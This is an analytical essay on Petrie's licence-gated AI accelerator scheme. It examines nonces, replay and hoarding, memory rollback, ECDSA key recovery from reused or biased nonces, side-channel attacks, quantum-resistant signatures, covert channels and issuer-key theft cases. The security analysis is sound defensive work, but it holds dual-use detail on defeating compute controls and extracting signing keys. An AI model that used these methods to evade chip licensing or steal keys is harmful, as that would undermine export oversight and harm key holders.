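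Petrie proposes attestation as the remedy, which would let the issuer limit the stock of unused licences. If the chip reports that the highest licence number it has used is 40, an issuer that will tolerate three unused licences can sign licences up to number 43 and then wait. Submitting an old report would not help the owner, because it would contain a lower number.

The issuer cannot sign licences in advance if nonces are random, because nobody knows a nonce before the chip draws it. The chip holds only one nonce at a time, so the owner can keep at most one unused licence per chip, or one per block in the embedded design.

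The owner could still build up a large allowance inside the chip. Petrie's security blocks add each new licence to whatever allowance remains, and he mentions no upper limit. An owner could load a licence, collect the next nonce and request another licence straight away. If the issuer grants up to two one-day licences a day to cover restarts, an owner who never restarts gains a spare day every day, and has 100 spare days after 100 days. A power cut resets the allowance to zero, but a careful data centre can avoid power cuts for a long time. Limiting the allowance would solve the problem. For thirty-day licences, a limit of 35 days would still let honest owners renew a few days early without losing anything.

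### Counting with fuses

Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses of the kind that already store a chip's minimum firmware version. He guesses that a current chip has tens or hundreds of them. A blown fuse cannot be reset, so each new licence uses up at least one, and 100 fuses can record at most 100 licences, or one every 18 days over five years. Seven bits of ordinary memory are enough to count to 100, but binary counting requires changing some ones back into zeros.

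Daily licences for five years would need about 1,825 fuses, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000 in his later paper. That is a small number for one gate, but if 10,000 blocks each kept their own count, the chip would need 20 million fuses.

Where fuses are scarce, Petrie would make each licence larger so that the chip needs fewer licences. This does not help with restarts, because each restart discards the remaining allowance and uses up another licence. A chip that restarted once a week would blow its 100 fuses in 100 weeks, whether each licence was good for 18 days or 180. It could not then record another licence and would be permanently locked. A maker could avoid this by having the chip switch to random nonces when the fuses run out, although the chip might as well use nonces from the start.

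### How long the nonce has to be

A random nonce might happen to match an earlier one, and the owner could then reuse the earlier licence. Petrie's footnote estimates this risk over five years, at the two billion licences a day mentioned earlier:

2 × 10⁹ × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences

He prints the result as 36 × 10¹², about ten times the correct figure, which makes his design look slightly worse than it is. With 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, the chance that a new one matches one from any earlier licence is about 1 in 10²⁶, not the 1 in 10²⁵ he gives.

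With shorter nonces the safety margin quickly disappears, because an owner can keep drawing nonces until one matches an old licence. If nonces had 64 bits and any licence worked on any block, an owner who held all 3.65 trillion old licences and drew one nonce per second from a block would find a match in about 58 days on average. If each licence named its block, only that block's 3,650 licences (two a day for five years) could match.

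The speed of drawing matters as well. Petrie mentions a one-second delay only for the variant with hidden bits, and without a delay a hardware generator could produce nonces far faster. The table gives the average time to find a match:

| Nonce length | Draws per second | If any block's old licence works | If only this block's old licences work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1 | 1 second | 14 days |
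| 32 bits | 1 million | Immediate | 1 second |
| 64 bits | 1 | 58 days | 160 million years |
| 64 bits | 1 million | 5 seconds | 160 years |
| 128 bits | 1 | 3 × 10¹⁸ years | 3 × 10²⁷ years |
| 128 bits | 1 million | 3 × 10¹² years | 3 × 10²¹ years |

The "any block" column is pessimistic, because no single owner would have every licence ever issued. Storing them all would take only about 300 terabytes, so the difficulty would be persuading the owners of a million chips to share theirs. Still, adding eight bytes to each nonce is an easy way to make the risk of an old licence matching a new nonce negligible.

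### Predictable challenges in bank cards

These calculations assume that every nonce is equally likely. In bank cards the equivalent number has sometimes been little more than a counter.

EMV is the system behind most chip cards. A cash machine or shop terminal sends the card the amount, the currency, the date and a 32-bit "unpredictable number". The card computes a message authentication code over these values, using a key it shares with the bank that issued it, and the bank checks the code before approving the transaction.

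In 2011 a Maltese customer of HSBC disputed withdrawals from a cash machine in Palma, Majorca, and the bank produced a detailed log. Bond, Choudary and colleagues found in *Chip and Skim* (2014) that 17 bits of the machine's unpredictable number never changed. The other 15 were a counter that cycled every three minutes.

This makes it possible to collect answers before the machine has asked for them, which Bond and colleagues call a pre-play attack:

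1. A criminal works out which numbers a certain cash machine will produce.
2. A tampered terminal in a shop asks a customer's card for codes that match those numbers. The customer thinks the payment is slow to go through, and thirty seconds may be enough for more than 100 codes.
3. The criminal loads the codes onto another card and takes it to the cash machine.
4. The second card waits until the machine produces one of the expected numbers, then returns the stored code.

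The researchers tried this with test cards whose keys they knew. The real card and the copy produced identical exchanges, so a cash machine could not have told them apart.

To find out how common weak numbers were, they built a recorder into a working debit card and made more than 1,000 transactions at 22 cash machines and five shop terminals. At 11 of the cash machines, five of the number's 32 bits were always zero. That suggests careless engineering, but it is not an exploitable weakness, because the other 27 bits allow 134 million values and further analysis found no other significant pattern. The counter in Palma is much stronger evidence that the attack was practical.

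The approval test for terminals required only that four consecutive numbers differ, so a counter always passed. Bond and colleagues suggest that an engineer in a hurry would prefer a counter, because random numbers might repeat and fail the test. But the chance of a repeat among four random 32-bit numbers is about 1 in 700 million, so convenience seems a more likely motive.

The researchers reported their findings to the industry in early 2012. In April of that year, EMVCo, which maintains the standard, began requiring numbers that were "truly unpredictable even given access to all previous numbers" and announced stricter testing.

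A second flaw was still unfixed almost two years later. The terminal generates the random number, but the bank relies on it, so someone who can alter messages between the two can replace even a perfectly random number with one for which they already have a code. According to the paper, a protocol specialist might want the party that relies on the number to generate it.

Cards also contain a transaction counter, which should at least stop a criminal from using the same code twice. But *Be Prepared* (Bond, Choudary and colleagues, 2015) reports cases of banks processing duplicate transactions without checking the counter. Offline payments also make the counter harder to check, because they can reach the bank out of order.

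A licence-gated chip avoids the second flaw because it both generates the nonce and checks the response. The issuer is in the bank's position only when it relies on evidence from the chip, and in the usual attestation procedure the party requesting the evidence already chooses the nonce.

### What predictable nonces would do to licensing

An owner who could predict a chip's nonces could send the next hundred to the issuer while still an approved customer and store the answers for later use. Unique nonces are enough to stop replays, but they must also be unpredictable to stop this kind of hoarding.

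Petrie would build each nonce from a block ID and a counter, so the nonces never repeat, but anyone can predict the next hundred. The issuer could read the counter and refuse to skip ahead, but without attestation it could not tell whether the chip had used the earlier licences. These blocks would therefore resist replays as well as blocks with random nonces do, but would prevent hoarding no better than numbered licences do.

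Random number generators can fail too. Bond and colleagues describe three kinds of weakness: counters and clocks used directly, simple software generators with a guessable starting value, and generators that an attacker can force into a known state. The last is the most worrying in a licensed chip, because the owner controls the power and can restart the chip at will. If the generator started from the same state after every restart, its first nonce would always be the same, and one licence would unlock the chip each time.

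Petrie proposes generating nonces with ring oscillators, loops of logic gates whose timing varies slightly with electrical noise. One published design uses only 70 transistors. He also proposes combining several sources of randomness with XOR, which gives an unpredictable bit as long as one source is unpredictable and independent of the rest. But sources on the same chip share a temperature and often a power supply, so an owner might be able to disturb them all at once.

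A partial failure could be enough to let an owner reuse an old licence. If a fault left only 20 bits of the nonce unpredictable, there would be about a million possible nonces. An owner with 3,650 old licences for the block would find a match after about 290 draws, or five minutes at one draw per second. A test that compared four numbers would almost never catch this fault, so a maker would have to examine the circuit itself at the voltages and temperatures an attacker might choose.

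### Restoring the chip's memory

An owner might also return the chip's memory to an earlier state. Suppose the record of used licences is in a flash memory chip beside the accelerator. The owner copies the flash, loads licence 41, uses it up and writes the copy back. The record now ends at 40 again, so the accelerator accepts licence 41 a second time. Keeping the record in fuses prevents this. Petrie points out that signing the flash record would not, because the old copy has a valid signature too.

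Nonces are vulnerable to the same attack if the maker stores them in unprotected flash so that they survive a power failure. The owner copies the flash while the chip is waiting for an answer, uses the licence, and then restores the copy, so that the chip is waiting for the same answer again. It is safer to keep the nonce in memory inside the chip and lose it when the power fails, although an honest owner will then occasionally have to ask for a second licence.

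Some attackers may be able to erase a chip's memory but not restore it to a chosen state. Erasing the nonce does no harm if the chip then draws a new one and starts with no allowance. Erasing the counter is much worse, because a count of zero normally means the chip has never used a licence, so every old licence would work again. The maker can guard against this by setting the count to 1 in the factory and having the chip refuse to work if the count is ever zero.

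Having to attack many chips is less of an obstacle here than it is with lasers or voltage glitches. If software on the server can write to the flash, an owner can use a script to restore the flash on 10,000 chips to an earlier state.

### Sending the chip its own challenge

In a reflection attack, the attacker sends a challenge back to the party that issued it. In van Oorschot's example, Alice and Bob share a strong key, and each proves their identity by hashing the other's challenge together with the key. An attacker posing as Bob receives a challenge from Alice, opens a second conversation with her and sends her the same challenge. Alice computes the answer, and the attacker returns it to her in the first conversation.

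An owner cannot trick a chip into generating its own licence if the chip checks licences with a public key, because the chip cannot produce the issuer's signature. The trick could work if the chip shares a key K with the issuer and uses K for both licences and attestations. Suppose a licence has the tag MAC(K, (ID, N, a)) and an attestation has the tag MAC(K, (ID, N, f)), where N is the nonce, a is the allowance and f is the firmware measurement. If a and f are the same length, the owner can pose as the issuer, ask the chip to attest with its own pending nonce as the challenge, and return the result as a licence. The chip would read its firmware measurement as an allowance, probably a very large one.

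The designer can prevent this by including the word "licence" or "attestation" in every message before computing the tag, or by using a separate key for each purpose.

### What to do with an unanswered challenge

A challenge carried by hand may wait days for an answer. With signed licences, it is probably best for the chip to keep one challenge and return it whenever the server requests one, until a valid licence arrives or the power fails. If a licence gets lost, the issuer can safely send an identical copy, because the chip will accept it only once.

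If every request produced a new nonce instead, any faulty or malicious program on the server could invalidate a licence in transit by requesting another nonce. The owner could also request nonces rapidly until one matched an old licence. Keeping several challenges open would solve the first problem but let the owner stockpile licences: with thirty open challenges and one-day licences, the owner could collect a month's supply.

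Even a single open challenge lets an owner obtain a licence in January and save it until June, as long as the chip keeps its power. That matters little if the licence grants one day, but if it grants thirty days and the owner has 10,000 chips, the saved licences provide 300,000 chip-days of computing. The chip could therefore discard an unanswered challenge after a week or so. This would only require counting the time since it generated the nonce, not tracking the date. A week should be long enough for someone to carry a memory stick to the issuer and back.

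## What a recorded exchange gives away

Suppose an attacker has recorded every challenge that chips have sent to an issuer and every licence it has returned. In a sound public-key design, these recordings do not help the attacker forge the next licence, because the security definition by Goldwasser and colleagues already allows for them.

Bitcoin is a large-scale test of this, because anyone can download its users' ECDSA signatures and a successful forger could take their money. Breitner and Heninger's *Biased Nonce Sense* searched a copy from September 2018 that held 976 million signatures, in which about 40 million keys had signed more than once. The search took 38 processor-years and recovered 302 of those private keys, about one in 134,000, whose owners' software had chosen its secret numbers badly. It covered only a few kinds of fault, so it cannot show that the other keys are safe,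 but widespread thefts would probably have been noticed.

### When two licences share a secret number

The exceptions come from the way the issuer signs. To recall the ECDSA equation:

s = k⁻¹ (H(m) + r · sk)

The issuer should choose a new secret number k for each signature, and r depends only on k. All the arithmetic is modulo n, a large prime fixed by the curve. Cryptographers often call k a nonce too, but it is separate from the chip's nonce N, which need not be secret.

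If the issuer uses the same k for two licences, both signatures have the same r, so an eavesdropper can easily spot the mistake. Subtracting one equation from the other removes sk:

s₁ − s₂ = k⁻¹ (H₁ − H₂)

The eavesdropper can now solve for k, and then for the private key:

k = (H₁ − H₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

sk = (s₁ · k − H₁) / r

As a toy example, suppose n = 23, r = 3, and the two licences have hashes 10 and 4 and s-values 20 and 5. Then k = (10 − 4)/(20 − 5) = 6/15. Dividing by 15 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 20, because 15 × 20 = 300, which is 1 modulo 23. So k = 6 × 20 = 120, which is 5 modulo 23, and sk = (20 × 5 − 10)/3 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23. A computer can do this calculation for a real 256-bit key in a fraction of a second.

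Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, which ran only software that Sony had signed. In a talk in December 2010, a group called fail0verflow announced that it could work out Sony's private key. Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* (2010) explained that the key could let owners sign their own code. Within a week of the talk, Francois Grieu wrote in an online discussion that Sony had used the same secret number in several signatures. Two such signatures are enough to work out the key, so the attackers needed no access to Sony's signing machine.

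The slides for *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) list encrypted and signed startup code, a hypervisor and one-time fuses among the protections on Sony's console. None of these could distinguish a forged signature from a genuine one. A licence-gated accelerator would have the same problem if its issuer signed carelessly, no matter how well the maker had built the gate.

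### Numbers that are slightly predictable

An issuer can also lose its key without ever repeating k. For any guess at the private key, the equation gives the k that the issuer must have used:

k = s⁻¹ (H(m) + r · sk)

A wrong guess at the key gives a value of k that looks like a random 256-bit number. If a faulty generator only produces values of k up to 128 bits long, a wrong guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of giving a k that small for one licence, and a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance for two. There are about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so two licences leave roughly one candidate.

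Nobody could try that many guesses, but a shortcut exists. The attacker turns the equations into a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in which the small values of k correspond to an unusually short line between two points. Standard algorithms can find that line. For a 256-bit curve, Breitner and Heninger recovered keys from very few signatures:

| Length of every k | Bits short of 256 | Fewest signatures in theory | Signatures used |
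|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 128 | 2 | 2 |
| 170 bits | 86 | 3 | 3 |
| 190 bits | 66 | 4 | 4 |
| 242 bits | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| 248 bits | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The attack with two signatures worked 75% of the time. The method also works on longer values of k if they all begin or end with the same bits.

Lattice methods stop being practical when the bias is smaller than three or four bits. Fourier analysis can exploit very small biases but needs at least 2³² signatures, or about 4.3 billion. An issuer with a million chips, one gate per chip and monthly licences would take about 350 years to sign that many. In the embedded design, with two billion licences a day, it would take just over two days. An eavesdropper would still have to collect the signatures, but the shorter time is a good reason to avoid signing separately for every block.

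### Signing machines that leak as they work

A good random number generator is not enough to protect the key if the machine leaks information about k while it signs. In 2019 and 2020, researchers showed that an attacker could recover the key from signing times alone.

*Minerva*, by the CRoCS research group at Masaryk University, describes an attack on a smart card that performed one extra step for each bit of k, so signing took slightly less time when k was shorter. Among 2,100 random values of k, about eight will be at least eight bits short, and the signing times help to identify them. The attack recovered the key from 2,100 signatures in about half an hour, using an ordinary card reader and a laptop. The card had probably used a "fast" signing function whose documentation warned against using it for secure data.

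In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2020) found similar leaks in trusted platform modules, which are security components in ordinary computers. They recovered the key from an Intel version after about 1,300 observations, and from a certified STMicroelectronics chip after fewer than 40,000. They also attacked a server over a network by timing 45,000 login attempts.

An owner could try the same on an issuer by measuring how long each licence takes to arrive. A company with 1,000 chips on daily licences would collect 45,000 timings in 45 days, but on monthly licences it would need almost four years. Traffic at a busy issuer would make the timings less precise, and CRoCS does not regard attacks between two machines on the same network switch as truly remote. The issuer can remove most of the risk by sending every licence a fixed time after the request.

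Physical access makes the attack much easier. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) attacked the step that calculates k⁻¹ in chips from Infineon, a large maker of security hardware. Infineon's code disguised k by multiplying it by a random 32-bit number, but a computer can try every number of that length. Roche opened a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, held an electromagnetic probe near its chip and recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes. He selected six recordings that suited his method, and five of them revealed the key, or about one in every 40 signatures recorded. The analysis was mostly done by hand and took about 24 hours.

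According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security certifications, so an issuer should be cautious about relying on certification. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-31724* (2024) also lists an HSM as affected, the YubiHSM 2 with firmware older than 2.4.0. An outsider could not attack an issuer's HSM this way, but an employee left alone with it for an hour might.

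The owner of an accelerator has far more than an hour to attack it. If the chip signs attestations with ECDSA, the owner can attach a probe and request as many attestations as the chip will produce. But this attack threatens only the device key, which is far less useful to a smuggler than the issuer's key.

### Calculating the secret number from the message

An issuer can avoid bad random numbers by signing without random numbers. Kudelski Security's *Lattice-free half-half attack on Bitcoin and Ethereum* (2023) describes RFC 6979, a published method for doing this, as the usual remedy. The signing machine calculates k from the private key and the hash of the message, using a keyed hash function. Different licences get unrelated values of k. Signing the same licence twice produces the same signature, so an eavesdropper learns nothing new from the second one.

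This would have prevented Sony's mistake, and Breitner and Heninger say it would prevent every attack in their paper. A chip checks a signature the same way however the issuer chose k, so an issuer could switch methods without changing the accelerators.

Calculating k deterministically does not stop a machine from leaking k through its timing or electromagnetic emissions. It also creates a small new risk. Suppose an attacker gets the same licence signed twice and disturbs the machine during one of the runs, flipping a bit of the hash after the machine has calculated k. The two signatures then share k but cover different hashes, so the attacker can recover the key by trying each of the 256 bits that might have flipped. Mixing fresh randomness into the calculation of k prevents this, and k stays unpredictable even if that randomness is poor.

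### A public key that cannot be changed

An attacker with a large quantum computer could forge new licences using only the public key, so recording exchanges or collecting licences in advance would not help.

The danger therefore depends on how long the chips stay in use. An accelerator designed in 2027 might go on sale in 2029 and still be running in 2034. Petrie builds the public key into the circuit, so nobody could replace it on those chips. A key in firmware is easier to change, but only if the chip checks firmware updates with a signature that also resists quantum computers.

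Some roots of trust have slots for spare keys. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes an open-source security chip that stores four ordinary keys and four quantum-resistant ones in 464 bytes of one-time memory. Each slot is blank, in use or revoked, and the chip can change a slot's status after sale. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra has 16 slots for hashes of the maker's keys. But a spare key works only if the chip already has a circuit or firmware that can check its type of signature, so the maker has to choose the algorithm years before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

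### What quantum-resistant licences would cost

The main candidates are ML-DSA, which Caliptra uses, and SLH-DSA, which OpenTitan uses. SLH-DSA relies only on a hash function. The signer starts with a large set of secret numbers, and the public key is a short value that depends on all of them. A signature reveals values that depend on the message, and the chip hashes them repeatedly and checks whether the result matches the public key.

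| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Quantum-resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, P-384 curve | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | No |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Yes |

Any of these would work for a chip with one gate, because even 8 kilobytes a month is trivial and the chip can use an ordinary processor core to check the signature. The embedded design is harder because each of the 10,000 blocks needs its own checker.

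ML-DSA works with polynomials of 256 coefficients, each 23 bits long. Storing one polynomial takes 5,888 bits, or about 35,000 transistors at six per bit, which is nearly all of the 40,000 that Petrie allows for a whole block. If each checker were designed to use little memory and held three polynomials at a time, 10,000 checkers would use about 1.3% of an H100's transistors for that memory alone. That share is tolerable, but it is more than twice Petrie's estimate for the entire mechanism.

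SLH-DSA probably fits better, despite its longer signatures. Checking a signature takes roughly 2,100 hash computations. A circuit of about 10,000 gates can compute each hash in around 500 clock cycles, so a check takes about a million cycles, or a millisecond at 1 GHz. That is similar to the compact ECDSA checkers by Wenger and Hutter, which also need a hash circuit.

Separate SLH-DSA signatures for 10,000 blocks would come to 79 megabytes per renewal. A hash tree would reduce this to about 4.5 megabytes. The server hashes the nonces in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. The issuer signs only that value, so it signs once per chip instead of 10,000 times. Each block receives the common signature and the 14 hashes, of 32 bytes each, that it needs to confirm that its own nonce is in the tree.

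Some hash-based schemes limit how often the issuer can sign. OpenTitan supports a variant of SLH-DSA meant for about a million signatures per key. That is plenty for firmware, but an issuer with a million chips on monthly licences would reach the limit in a month.

Caliptra's fuses also provide for LMS, an older hash-based scheme in which the issuer must never use the same part of its secret twice. If an issuer restored its signing machine from a backup and lost track of which parts it had used, it could sign two licences with the same part, and someone who had recorded both might be able to forge a third. LMS would therefore be risky for an issuer that signs thousands of licences a day on several machines.

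### What the exchanges reveal about the owner

Even if nobody can forge a licence, the requests reveal information about the owner's business. A request with a device identity shows that a particular chip exists and is probably working. A year of requests shows how many chips the owner has, when new ones arrived and which ones stopped sending them.

If makers number their chips in order, a few requests also reveal roughly how many chips exist. The Allies used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. The blog page *Wikileaks Movie "The Fifth Estate" pirated my "Xbox Hacking" Slides* mentions a hacker who did the same in 2010 with 14,000 Xbox serial numbers. The usual estimate is

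total ≈ M (1 + 1/c) − 1

where c is the number of items seen and M is the highest number among them. If an eavesdropper sees 20 chips and the highest number is 95,000, the estimate is about 99,700. A maker can prevent this by giving chips random identities, though an eavesdropper could still count the chips that make requests.

Request times reveal how heavily the chips are used. If an allowance covers 720 hours of computing and a chip requests more every 40 days, it has been busy about 75% of the time. If thousands of chips in one building go from 40 days to 30, their owner may have started a large training run. Restarts are even easier to see in Petrie's embedded design, where each one triggers a request from every block. A rival could learn about an outage before the owner's customers did. An allowance based on calendar time would reveal less about use, but the chip would need a trusted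 clock.

A nonce that combines a block ID with a counter shows how many licences the block has used since it left the factory, which is a useful clue to its age and how often it has restarted. A random nonce avoids this because it reveals nothing about the block.

Encrypting the connection hides the identities and nonces from a network operator or a foreign intelligence service, but not the timing, destination or size of the messages. A request from 1,000 chips is much longer than a request from ten. If the owner collected all requests and sent them once a day in a message of fixed length, an eavesdropper would learn very little, though a chip that restarted just after the daily message might wait almost a day for its licence. Someone could also record encrypted requests now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer, unless the connection uses quantum-resistant encryption.

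Neither measure hides much from the issuer, which needs the identities to decide which chips to license. Larger allowances would give the issuer fewer observations, but would let a missing chip run for longer. For export control, collecting much of this information is arguably the purpose of the scheme. A company outside the United States might still object to letting a foreign government see when it trains its models, particularly if that government also advises its competitors.

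### Data hidden in a challenge

Some data centres have no connection to outside networks, to prevent theft of the models or documents inside. A licence-gated chip there would regularly have to send out a random-looking number, called a nonce. If someone had tampered with the chip's design, it could encrypt stolen data and output the result as its nonce. Well-encrypted data looks random, so no statistical test would distinguish it from a real nonce.

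Petrie lists preventing such leaks as a security goal, and acknowledges that sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces may worry the owners of isolated data centres. With 100,000 chips on daily licences, 10 kilobytes per chip comes to a gigabyte a day. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 1,000 days to leak. But a thief may need only a 256-bit encryption key, which fits in two 128-bit nonces, so even a chip with a single gate and monthly licences could leak the key in two months.

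Petrie's alternative, counter-based nonces, would mostly solve this. The owner knows the block's ID and how many licences it has used, so the owner's server can predict the next challenge and forward nothing else. However, every block would need permanent memory, and an approved owner could again hoard licences.

A cheaper solution might be for the owner's server to disguise the chip's nonce, N. The server picks a random number R and sends the issuer a hash of N and R together. The issuer signs the hash, and the server gives the chip both the licence and R. The chip hashes its own N with R and checks that the result matches the licence. An old licence still fails, because the owner cannot find an R that makes a new nonce produce an old hash. The chip chooses N without knowing R, so it cannot control the hash that the server sends to the issuer.

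Two smaller leaks would remain. A chip could slowly leak data by varying when it requests a licence, which the owner can prevent by sending requests on a fixed schedule. Attestation is a bigger problem, because the chip can hide data in an ECDSA signature through its choice of the nonce k. Even if the maker promises that the chip calculates k from the message, the owner cannot check this without the device key.

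### Data hidden in a licence

Licences could also carry hidden messages to the chip. Petrie also wants to prevent the security blocks from manipulating computations, and a hidden fault might cause a chip to make errors only after it receives an instruction. The allowance field is an obvious place to hide that instruction, since a licence for 721 hours could mean something different from a licence for 720. An owner can guard against this by accepting only standard amounts.

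The signature is harder to inspect. The issuer can try different values of k until the first 20 bits of r match the bits it wants to send. This takes about a million attempts, probably less than a minute on an ordinary computer. If a renewal has 10,000 separately signed blocks, it could carry 25 kilobytes of instructions this way, and every signature would still be valid.

People without the issuer key can use a smaller channel. Breitner and Heninger point out that if (r, s) is a valid ECDSA signature, so is (r, −s). Anyone who carries a licence to the data centre can therefore add one bit per licence by choosing between the two forms, or 1,250 bytes across 10,000 blocks. In 2015, Bitcoin adopted a rule of using the smaller of the two s values. A licensed chip, or the server in front of it, could reject signatures with the larger one.

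To prevent the issuer from hiding instructions in its signatures, the protocol needs a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature. RSA, an older public-key system, can work this way if the rules fix every part of the message format. A 3,072-bit RSA signature takes 384 bytes. BLS, a newer scheme, needs only 48 bytes but takes much more computation to check. Quantum computers would break both. The quantum-resistant standards ML-DSA and SLH-DSA leave the signer choices that nobody else can check. An operator of an isolated data centre who is worried about hidden instructions would therefore have to give up some protection against quantum computers, at least with the current standards.

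Unique signatures help only if the owner checks each licence before it reaches the chip, because a chip with a hidden fault might accept extra data from an invalid licence. The owner's server can do this check with a public key. If the chip and the issuer share a secret instead, the owner cannot tell a genuine 16-byte tag from 16 bytes of instructions.

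## Theft of the issuer key and the splitting of signing power

The discussion so far has assumed that only the issuer can use the issuer key. Anyone who copied it could answer a chip's challenge on a laptop, and the chip would accept the licence as if the issuer had signed it. Petrie expects that such a thief could write unlimited licences and bypass his off-switch completely. The thief would not have to defeat the thousands of gates on each chip, because the key can open every gate on every chip that accepts its signatures.

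### Why a leaked key keeps working

An issuer can replace a leaked private key in seconds, but the chips it controls still check licences with the old public key. In Petrie's embedded design, that public key is part of the circuit, so the only complete remedy is to replace the chips. At $30,000 each, a million accelerators would cost $30 billion, and owners who benefited from the leak would have no reason to hand theirs in. A public key in firmware is easier to replace, but those owners would refuse the update.

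The issuer might not notice the theft of its key, because a thief can sign licences on another machine without contacting the issuer or affecting its equipment.

An intruder can also misuse the key without copying it. Someone who takes over the server that sends requests to the HSM holding the key can get it to sign anything, and a bribed employee could do the same. This misuse ends when the issuer removes the intruder, whereas a copied key works for as long as the chips do.

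The damage an intruder can do in the meantime depends on the type of licence. With Petrie's numbered licences, five years of monthly renewals for 10,000 smuggled chips would take 600,000 signatures, which a machine signing 1,000 a second could produce in ten minutes. With random nonces, the intruder can sign only for challenges the chips have already produced, so one visit yields one licence per chip. The chip also needs to limit the allowance a licence can grant, or the intruder could write a single licence for fifty years.

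### The firmware key can do the same damage

If firmware enforces the licence, theft of the maker's signing key is as dangerous as theft of the issuer's, because the thief can sign firmware that has no licence check. Rollback protection doesn't help, since the thief can give the altered firmware any version number. Petrie points out that, even without a theft, a chip accepts any signed release newer than the minimum version it has recorded. A flawed release could therefore stay usable indefinitely on chips last updated before it.

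Petrie's embedded gates are circuits, so new firmware cannot remove them. A stolen firmware key might still let an owner falsify attestations, but the owner would need a valid licence for every gate.

### SecurID: a stolen list of secrets

RSA, an American security company, sold SecurID tokens that displayed a new login code about once a minute. Each token calculated its codes from the time and a secret "seed", and the customer's server did the same calculation with its own copy. RSA also kept copies of the seeds.

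In March 2011 RSA disclosed that intruders had stolen information about SecurID. They got in through an infected spreadsheet attached to an email. In June RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against Lockheed Martin, an American arms maker, and offered to replace many customers' tokens. About 40 million tokens were in use, and RSA's parent company set aside $66 million for the response. Former employees later told *Wired* that the intruders had taken the seeds.

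The token seeds resemble the database that an issuer would need if it shared a secret key with each chip. Stolen seeds were not always enough to log in, because the attacker also had to match a token to its user and usually needed a PIN. A forged licence would face no such second check. Tokens were also far easier to replace than chips would be, since a token costs a few dollars and its user wants a secure one.

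### Storm-0558: a key that opened too much

In 2023 a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to American officials. Microsoft's servers let users into their mailboxes when they presented a signed token, and the group had a key that could sign such tokens. According to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*, the intrusion reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

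Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in 2021, but ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* notes that it was still in use in 2023. A second fault made the theft much worse, because Microsoft's servers also accepted tokens signed with this consumer key for business and government accounts. The official review by the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the stolen key and this fault together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account". Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024), which quotes the review, adds that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

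According to BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure*, the State Department discovered the intrusion in its mailbox logs, and Microsoft stopped it with a series of changes to its own servers. A chip issuer could not rely on either method, because the chip checks its licence in the owner's building, where the owner controls any logs, and the issuer cannot change the check remotely.

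### MSI: fingerprints fixed in fuses

The leak from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, is the closest of the three cases to chip licensing. It involved Boot Guard, a feature of Intel processors that checks the first firmware a computer runs. The computer's maker creates the signing keys and burns a fingerprint of one public key into fuses, where nobody can change it.

In the spring of 2023, a group called Money Message broke into MSI, demanded a ransom, and began publishing the stolen data when MSI refused to pay. Binarly (2023), a firmware security company, found private keys in MSI's leaked source code, including firmware image signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. Early coverage, including Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, put the second figure at 116. Binarly also found that the leak affected devices from other companies, including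 Lenovo and Supermicro. In Decipher's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*, Intel said that system manufacturers generate these keys and that they are not Intel's own.

Boot Guard splits signing between two keys, which should have limited the damage. The manufacturer uses the key whose fingerprint is fused into the chip to sign a file called the Key Manifest. The manifest authorises a second key, which is used to sign the rules for the firmware. If only the second key had leaked, MSI could have signed a new manifest for a replacement, but Binarly found both keys in the leak.

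MSI urged customers to install firmware only from its official website. That advice is sensible for people who want to keep intruders out, and anyone exploiting the keys still had to get altered firmware onto a victim's machine. The owner of a licence-gated accelerator, however, might want a forged licence and could load it without having to break in.

### What an HSM can and cannot limit

An HSM would have prevented a theft like MSI's, because a key that never leaves an HSM cannot be stolen along with a company's source code. Nobody can say whether an HSM would have stopped Storm-0558, because the method of theft is unknown.

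An issuer could also limit misuse by capping the number of licences its HSM signs each day, but a cap on the total would miss most smuggling. A million chips on monthly licences need about 33,300 signatures a day, and 10,000 smuggled chips would add only 333, or 1%. Legitimate demand would vary by more than that whenever a large data centre restarted.

A limit for each device identity would work better. The HSM could hold a list of approved chips and license only those, allowing each chip one 30-day licence every 25 days, plus a few for restarts. A separate office should sign the list with its own key, because otherwise an intruder who controls the request server could add the smuggled chips before requesting licences for them. Some HSMs can run rules like these, though the extra code gives attackers something new to probe.

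### A public record of every licence

Website certificates offer a model for detecting false licences. Chrome and several other browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from independent log operators to record it publicly. If someone tricks or breaks into a certificate authority to get a false certificate, the website's owner can then find it in the logs.

A licensed chip could likewise require a receipt from a log, signed with the log operator's own key. The log would store only a hash of each licence, so outsiders would learn how many licences the issuer signed and when, but not which chips they were for. A million chips on monthly licences would add about 384 megabytes of hashes to the log each year. An auditor could pick hashes at random and ask the issuer for the approved request behind each one.

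A log can lead the issuer to remove an intruder, but after a theft it only confirms that a key built into the chips is no longer safe. The log's operator could also refuse receipts for licences that the issuer disowned. The stolen key would then be useless on its own, and the operator would in effect become a second issuer.

### Separate keys for separate batches

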